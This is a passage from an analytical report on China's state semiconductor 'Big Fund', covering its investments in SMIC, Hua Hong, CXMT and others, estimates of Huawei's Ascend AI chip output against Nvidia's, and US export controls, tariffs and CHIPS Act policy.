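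In June 2025 DIGITIMES reported that the fund would concentrate on weak areas such as lithography and chip design software. In August 2026 a Phase III vehicle put 950 million yuan into Primarius, a Shanghai maker of such software, according to 东方财富网's *9.5亿元！大基金三期投资平台重金入局概伦电子* (2026). Primarius was raising money alongside its purchase of two suppliers of circuit designs. Competitive bidding set the price at 38.92 yuan a share, 38.8% above the minimum, which makes a hidden subsidy less likely than in a private deal.

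### AI chips, robots and DeepSeek

Phase III also invests outside the chip industry through its AI arm, the National AI Industry Investment Fund. TrendForce names three chip companies that the fund has backed. YunSilicon makes networking chips that let many processors in a data centre work on one task. TsingMicro designs chips that do calculations close to where the data is stored, including processors for running language models on phones and other devices. Beijing Aijieko Xin develops general-purpose AI accelerators. These small investments are spread across several technical approaches, which limits the losses if one fails. Huawei, the dominant Chinese designer of AI processors, has no outside shareholders, so the fund cannot buy a stake in it. Big Fund money also went to Galbot, a maker of humanoid robots, in a deal that DIGITIMES put at $362 million in March 2026.

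Phase III's most publicised AI investment was smaller than expected. In May 2026 the press reported that the Big Fund was in talks to lead the first outside fundraising by DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company known for its cheap and capable language models. When the round closed in June, DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of some 400 billion, including the new money. Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* that the largest backer was the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who put in around 20 billion. The National AI fund took a small direct stake with voting rights, which gives the state a say at DeepSeek, but Liang kept control. The earlier reports are not a reliable indication of how much Big Fund money the company received.

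### Phase III and fabs

Two reports from 2026 seem to contradict each other about where Phase III was investing. In August TrendForce wrote that it had turned from building mature fabs to packaging, equipment and AI chips. In November DIGITIMES reported that it was pivoting to 12-inch fabs and equipment acquisitions. TrendForce's account had some basis. When YMTC registered a company for its third fab, a $2.9 billion project, in September 2025, Hubei's state investors took part but the Big Fund did not. However, TrendForce covered investments made through Phase III's specialised vehicles and omitted its largest disclosed investment, which Phase III had made directly eight months before the report.

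That investment was in SMIC South, which Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) identifies as the subsidiary that runs SMIC's 7 nm process. On 29 December 2025 Phase III agreed to pay $1.832 billion for 8.36% of SMIC South, as part of a $7.78 billion round. SMIC contributed $3.66 billion and three Shanghai state investors $2.28 billion. The investors had to pay 40% by the end of 2025 and have until the end of 2026 to pay the rest. The six state banks that TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026) says joined the round took part only through their shares in Phase III, since SMIC's notice lists no banks among the investors.

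In the autumn of 2026, Huaxin Dingxin took a 15% stake in Hua Hong's third fab in Wuxi. It is a mature-node fab, the kind of project that Phase III was supposed to have left behind. At published prices, the stake cost about 14 times as much as Huaxin Dingxin's stake in Tiansui Xinyuan.

| Company | Business | Investor | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC South | Advanced foundry | Phase III directly | $1.832bn (about 13bn yuan) |
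| Hua Hong's third Wuxi fab | Mature-node foundry | Huaxin Dingxin | $626m (about 4.2bn yuan) |
| Primarius | Design software | Phase III vehicle | 950m yuan |
| Piotech Jianke | Bonding machines | Guotou Jixin | 450m yuan |
| Tiansui Xinyuan | Circuit designs | Huaxin Dingxin | 300m yuan |

These five deals total about 19 billion yuan, and the two fabs account for about nine-tenths of it. The fabs' true share is probably lower, because listed companies have to publish their large transactions, while many of Phase III's stakes in private suppliers have no public price. Still, although most of its deals are in equipment, materials and design, Phase III has changed the number and variety of investments more than where the large sums go. The 19 billion is only about 5% of registered capital, so the balance could look very different by the mid-2030s.

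### What the SMIC South price implies

The new investors paid $2.17 for each dollar of registered capital in SMIC South, whereas Phase II paid $1 in 2020. The difference gives a rough estimate of Phase II's gain, even though SMIC South's shares are not traded on an exchange.

Phase II invested $1.5 billion for 23.08% of the company. It kept its shares but bought none in the 2025 round, so the new shares diluted its stake to 14.89%. Phase III's price of $1.832 billion for 8.36% values the whole company, including the new cash, at about $21.9 billion. At that valuation, Phase II's stake is worth about $3.3 billion, or 2.2 times its cost, a gain of around 15% a year over five and a half years. Applying the old percentage to the new valuation would give $5.1 billion, overstating the stake's value by more than half.

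The estimate depends on a price that state investors negotiated among themselves. In September 2025 SMIC South had net assets of 57.5 billion yuan, or about $8.1 billion, and the deal valued it at roughly $14.1 billion before the new money, 75% more. The premium is defensible, since the subsidiary has few competitors in China and, according to SMIC, earned 3.9 billion yuan in 2024. But a high price paid by Phase III makes Phases I and II look more successful, and the Ministry of Finance is the largest shareholder in all three. A sale to an unconnected buyer would be better evidence of what SMIC South is worth.

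### Selling the older stakes

Phase I has passed its original investment period and is now mainly selling, while Phase II both buys and sells, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) reports a series of announcements of planned sales in early 2026, including one in February that the fund would reduce its holding in Anlogic, a Shanghai chip designer. Large shareholders in listed Chinese companies have to give notice before they sell in the market, so other investors know about sales in advance and the fund has reason to sell gradually.

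Shanghai's STAR Market has been the fund's main route for exiting investments, although the fund must wait for a lock-up period to end after each listing. The gains can be very large. Phase II was among the buyers when Hua Hong listed there in 2023 at 52 yuan a share. The shares closed at 223.5 yuan on 4 September 2026, according to 黄, so any that Phase II still held were worth 4.3 times what it had paid. That gain reflects the stock market's enthusiasm for Chinese chip companies as much as the fund's choice of investment, and the fund would push the price down if it tried to sell everything at once.

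SMIC completed its share swap for SMIC North in June 2026, issuing 547 million new Shanghai shares to the plant's minority owners. Cao (2026) calls this the largest merger or acquisition in the STAR Market's history and notes that it made the Big Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder. SMIC's filing (中芯国际, 2026) shows that Phase I received 357.3 million of the shares at an issue price of 74.20 yuan. These shares, equal to 4.17% of SMIC, replaced Phase I's 32% stake in SMIC North.

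At the issue price, those shares were worth 26.5 billion yuan, or about $3.9 billion. Phase I had paid $1.54 billion for its stake in 2016 and 2017, so the stake was worth about 2.5 times what it paid, a return of between 10 and 11% a year excluding any dividends. Private investors might have been satisfied with that return, which supports the view that the plant was a slow investment rather than a subsidy, despite its poor early returns.

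The plant's profits explain much of the improvement. Chipmakers write off the cost of their machines over five to seven years, and SMIC North had fully written off many of its own by 2025. Its net profit rose from 585 million yuan in 2023 to 1.68 billion in 2024, according to TrendForce, and Caixin (2025) reports 1.54 billion for the first eight months of 2025. Still, the purchase valued SMIC North at about 49 times its 2024 profit. SMIC could afford this because it paid in new shares, which reduced its other shareholders' stakes by about 6%. In return, those shareholders benefit, through SMIC, from all of the plant's future profits.

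Phase I has not yet sold these shares, and its return will depend on SMIC's share price when it does. It has, however, been selling its older SMIC shares in Hong Kong. According to 中芯国际 (2025), its Hong Kong subsidiary held 382.9 million of them at the end of 2025. By the following June it held 225 million, 41% fewer. Phase II has also used a share exchange. It was one of the sellers of Huali Microelectronics, a Shanghai foundry that Hua Hong agreed to buy with new shares in a deal worth 8.2 billion yuan (TrendForce, *China Foundry Push Accelerates with Nexchip RMB 35.5B Phase IV*, 2026).

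The next big test is the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, which were both turning to the stock market for capital by August 2026. TrendForce puts Phase II's direct holding in CXMT at about 8.73%. It puts Phase II's holding in YMTC at 11.38% and Phase I's at nearly 12%. These percentages will shrink when the companies issue shares. If CXMT sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, Phase II's 8.73% would become 7.86%. The fund could still gain a great deal, because a listing would give its shares a market price and a place to sell them. For YMTC, that price would be the first market valuation of the large sums that both phases invested.

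### American rules on investment and tariffs

The United States has tried to keep American investors out of companies the Big Fund supports. President Biden ordered restrictions in August 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They prohibit Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that produce advanced chips, design the most powerful AI processors, carry out advanced packaging, or develop chip-design software or important manufacturing equipment. Americans must also notify the Treasury of many investments in less advanced chip companies. A law signed in December 2025 made the programme permanent and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations.

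The rules deprive the Big Fund's companies of American partners and the advice, contacts and recruits that a good venture investor brings, but they do not freeze or penalise the fund's own money. The loss of American cash matters less now that Phase III has 344 billion yuan of pledges. The rules also exempt most purchases of publicly traded shares, so the fund can often still sell its shares to Americans after a company lists. SMIC is an exception, because a separate US order that predates the Treasury's rules bars Americans from buying its shares.

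US tariffs affect the sales of the fund's companies. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it finds harmful to American commerce and either unreasonable or discriminatory. The Trade Representative's first case against China's technology policies ended in March 2018 with findings on state-backed purchases of foreign companies, including the Big Fund's part in financing them. The United States then imposed a 25% tariff on Chinese chips that August, and the Biden administration raised it to 50% from January 2025.

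In December 2024 the US Trade Representative opened a second case, into China's mature-node chips. A year later the office concluded that China was unfairly seeking to dominate the industry, but set the additional tariff at zero for 18 months. The rate is to rise on 23 June 2027 to a level that the US government must announce at least 30 days beforehand. The older 50% tariff applies in the meantime.

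Both tariffs apply to chips imported from China as separate products. Many more enter the United States inside cars, appliances and electronics, and most of Hua Hong's customers are in China, so even a high rate in 2027 would affect only part of the output that the Big Fund has paid for.

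## How much AI computing power China can make, and the fund's part in it

### Processor dies, memory and packaging

An AI chip needs working processor dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), stacks of HBM, and a packaging line to join them. A shortage of any one limits the number of finished chips. In 2026 China is shortest of HBM, and a rough calculation for Huawei's newest AI processor, the Ascend 950, shows by how much.

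The 950 has two processor dies of about 400 mm² each, according to a September 2026 study of Huawei's chips by the research group Epoch AI. About 143 dies of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer, but defects ruin many of them. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, so about 35% of the 400 mm² dies would work, or 50 per wafer. The older Ascend 910C uses two dies of about 665 mm². About 80 of those fit on a wafer and 18% would work, or 14 per wafer. Making the dies 40% smaller would therefore give Huawei about three and a half times as many good ones from each wafer.

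If 80% of packages survive assembly, as Epoch AI also assumes, one wafer provides about 20 finished 950s. Estimates of SMIC's wafer capacity differ widely. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that China made fewer than 20,000 wafers at 7 nm and 5 nm, presumably per month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts 60,000 a month for SMIC alone in 2026. Even at 20,000 wafers a month, half of the capacity would be enough for 2.4 million Ascend 950s a year.

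Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies can supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version of the chip that uses HBM. The memory would come from CXMT and XMC, a much smaller company in Wuhan. CXMT should have 30,000 wafers a month assigned to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, but most of that capacity will come too late to matter this year. It also takes about five months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend. Because of these two delays, the 2026 estimate is a quarter of what 30,000 wafers a month would imply. SMIC needs only about 1,000 wafers a month to make the processor dies for 240,000 chips.

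SMIC's capacity is still not abundant. Making 10 million phone processors a year takes roughly 2,600 wafers a month at the yield above, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. They could be right about designers who can get memory elsewhere or do without HBM, particularly if Nikkei's figure is closer to the truth. TrendForce (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that SMIC plans to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of the year.

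Packaging capacity is harder to estimate. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have long experience in packaging, but joining large dies to HBM is more difficult than most of their work. If packaging is the limit, output will be lower than estimates based on memory supply.

### How Huawei gets round the memory shortage

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will nonetheless make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. It will do so by using foreign HBM and designing a chip that needs none. The last column of the table converts each group into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same peak arithmetic speed.

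| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Chips with Chinese HBM therefore supply only about a seventh of Huawei's computing power for the year, while chips with foreign HBM supply more than two-fifths. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory. The stockpile is better documented. Patel and colleagues found that China had acquired 13 million stacks, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the announcement and the enforcement of US controls in December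 2024. The stockpile will probably run out in 2026.

The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. Huawei designed it for the stage in which a language model reads a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. To write the answer, the processor must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory, so HBM matters more at that stage. Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Half of Huawei's units now use slower memory, which partly answers their argument, though those units suit a narrower range of work.

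CXMT is also moving to HBM3E, a better and more recent generation of HBM. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that it had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. At the end of October CXMT was planning to start regular production within two months, although only 20 to 30% of its chips worked, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix of South Korea, according to Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. At those yields CXMT needs about three times as many wafers as SK Hynix for the same output. A commercial company would normally wait. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, attributes CXMT's decision to go ahead to China's memory shortage and the limits on equipment imports.

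### What the missing lithography machines cost

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only ASML of the Netherlands sells them, and China cannot buy them. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines, whose light has a much longer wavelength and cannot print the finest lines in a single exposure, so it makes those lines by multiple patterning. In one version, the factory prints a line, coats its sides with a thin film and removes the original, which leaves two lines of film. Repeating the process gives four.

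STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newest process, N+3, and inferred that SMIC prints lines 128 nm apart and divides the spacing by four to reach about 32 nm (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026). The result is as dense as TSMC's N6, a process several generations old, but every added step takes machine time and risks misalignment or a defect. SMIC therefore gets fewer wafers from each machine and fewer good dies from each wafer, which raises the cost of each chip.

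SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%. The gap in efficiency is larger than the gap in density. In the STEEL tests, one of Apple's low-power cores was 20% faster than Huawei's main core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, though Huawei's core design accounts for some of that difference.

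China is replacing foreign lithography machines more slowly than other foreign chipmaking tools. In late 2025 Reuters reported that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, with looser terms for advanced lines that still need foreign machines. Such a rule helps the toolmakers the Big Fund backs, but a chipmaker could buy half its equipment by value from Chinese suppliers and still use only foreign machines for the hardest steps. MERICS's *Semiconductors*, an overview by a German research institute on China, says that SMIC began testing a deep-ultraviolet machine from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng in September 2025, and that volume production often comes years after testing. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

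Most of the tools for hybrid bonding are still outside the US controls, and China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of one type of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei plans to stack processor dies in its Ascend chips from 2030, which would raise density without finer lines. But both dies in a stack have to work. At the defect rate used earlier, half of the stacks made from two phone-sized dies would work, compared with roughly 1% of those made from two 800 mm² dies.

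### China's output beside Nvidia's

Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million are equivalent to 23 million. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but supplies less than 4% as much computing power, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Huawei compares better on price. If its 950DT costs $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 costs $40,000, Nvidia's chip offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

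Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI compute production in Epoch AI's model, so all Chinese designers together would make around 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's output. The others include Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) notes that Iluvatar CoreX's published results have its Tiangai 300 beating Nvidia's H200 on selected measures, but a fast chip adds little to national output if its designer cannot get dies and memory.

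Data centres show the same gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the rooftop cooling units, estimated how much heat these could remove, and used that to work out the site's likely power and number of chips. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

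Horinger is among China's largest AI data centres, but much of its technology is foreign. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC, which Huawei had obtained in breach of export controls, and HBM from South Korea. Buildings and electricity are less of a problem. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States, a far smaller gap than the one in chips.

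Peak speed is also a poor guide to how well a chip works in practice. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends with Huawei engineers on hand, could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier. In December 2026 TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This is good evidence that Chinese chips can serve a widely used model, though not that they can train a new one.

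### What the fund contributed

The Big Fund owns shares in a major Chinese supplier of each input: SMIC for processor dies, CXMT for HBM, and JCET and Tongfu for packaging. These holdings do not show how much the fund increased the companies' output, because it picked companies that were already leaders, and leaders tend to grow faster anyway. A good study would compare them with similar companies that the fund turned down, but China has no other foundry comparable to SMIC.

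Research on Chinese subsidies in general gives reason for caution. Branstetter, Li and Ren, in *Picking Winners?* (2022), compared listed companies that received different amounts of direct subsidy between 2007 and 2018. Subsidies tended to go to less productive companies, and the recipients' productivity grew more slowly afterwards. But the study covers cash subsidies across all industries, and an equity investor that holds shares for a decade and sits on the board may choose companies differently.

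The fund's disclosed investments in SMIC and its plants since 2015 total about $7.9 billion. In 2025 alone, SMIC's capital spending was $8.1 billion, according to TrendForce, and it expected to spend about as much in 2026. So SMIC paid for most of its expansion with its own earnings, loans, and money from other shareholders. Its 2020 Shanghai listing raised about 53 billion yuan, including 3.5 billion from the fund's second phase.

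The fund invested in SMIC South in 2020, when few private investors would have wanted to because the company was about to lose access to the equipment for smaller nodes. SMIC South now runs SMIC's 7 nm process. Money from Phases I and II probably brought that process forward by some years, whereas SMIC could have raised much of Phase III's $1.8 billion elsewhere.

The fund did less for memory, which is now the scarcer input. Phase I's big memory investment was in YMTC, which makes NAND, and NAND cannot be used as HBM. The city of Hefei financed CXMT's early growth, and the Big Fund invested later. Patel and colleagues say Phase III put $2 billion into CXMT, but that sum matches the 14.6 billion yuan that Phase II put into CXMT's affiliate in 2023, so they probably named the wrong phase.

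Huawei's own spending is the most serious alternative to the Big Fund as an explanation for China's AI chip capacity. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, almost as much as the fund has put into SMIC in a decade. Huawei had bought almost none in 2022. It also created SiCarrier, a chip equipment maker that has raised $2.8 billion. According to the Financial Times report cited by TrendForce, three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips could together produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. Some of the money for these investments may come from local governments, but little appears to come from the Big Fund.

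US controls also created demand. Chinese chip designers that can no longer use TSMC have to wait for capacity at SMIC. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. SMIC's profit nearly tripled from a year earlier. The Big Fund helped build the capacity those customers now fill, so the two explanations are partly complementary.

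Institutes that follow the industry mostly credit the fund with adding capacity rather than achieving technological leadership. Goodrich (2024), in *China's Evolving Semiconductor Strategy*, noted that China's share of the world's 300 mm chip capacity had risen from 12% in 2014 to nearly a quarter, and that Chinese companies owned a growing part of it. But Goodrich found that China still relied on imported machines already in its fabs, and concluded that "money alone won't close the technology gap". MERICS now sees Huawei as the central force in the state's effort. It also says that China has invested more than 686 billion yuan through the fund, but that figure is the combined capital of the fund's three phases, much of which has not yet been spent.

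### Do the controls slow Chinese AI or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls can point to the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, instead of 300,000, if HBM were available for every advanced processor die. They generously assumed that Huawei could have almost all of SMIC's advanced output, but a much smaller share would still leave a large gap between the two figures. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese HBM. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) identifies export controls as the main limit on Huawei's ability to catch up.

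Relaxing the controls on finished chips could affect China's computing power more than anything its factories do in the next two years. In January 2026, the United States approved exports of Nvidia's H200 to China under strict conditions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures support this, since an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100 and Huawei will make fewer than a million H100-equivalents this year.

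Critics reply that the controls have given Chinese suppliers customers they could not otherwise have won. Huawei's equipment spending and SMIC's full order book are good evidence of this. Chinese AI companies that must use Ascends also find faults in Huawei's software, which Huawei can then fix. Industry observers quoted in the state newspaper Global Times, in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes the rules. SMIC's record revenue of $3.19 billion partly supports this claim, although much of that revenue comes from mature-node chips. But if the shift is irreversible, tighter controls can no longer do much to cause it.

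The two sides are partly arguing about different periods. China is replacing imported chips with domestic ones, but the domestic supply is still small compared with the imports it has lost. Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario, where China reaches 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30% of them for HBM. This is at least 13 times Huawei's output in 2026, but no more than 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. The export controls have therefore deprived China of a great deal of compute this decade, though they may leave it with a stronger chip industry in the next. It is less certain how much they have slowed Chinese AI, because Chinese labs have released capable models with far fewer chips than their American rivals.

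Until November 2026 those labs could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The rule should send more customers to Huawei and Cambricon. But CXMT cannot quickly make more HBM, so in 2027 the extra demand is likely to cause higher prices and longer waits before it raises output much.

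### The CHIPS Act and Intel

The Big Fund buys stakes in companies it selects individually, nearly all of them Chinese, while the United States supports its chip industry with grants and tax credits. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, mostly grants, and a tax credit worth 25% of investment in plants and equipment, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. Any company that builds a qualifying plant can claim the credit, and foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung received large grants.

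In August 2025 the US government moved closer to the Chinese method by taking a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel already expected this money. About $5.7 billion was CHIPS grants it had won but not yet received, and the other $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it has less formal influence at Intel than Phase II has at Hua Hong's second fab in Wuxi.
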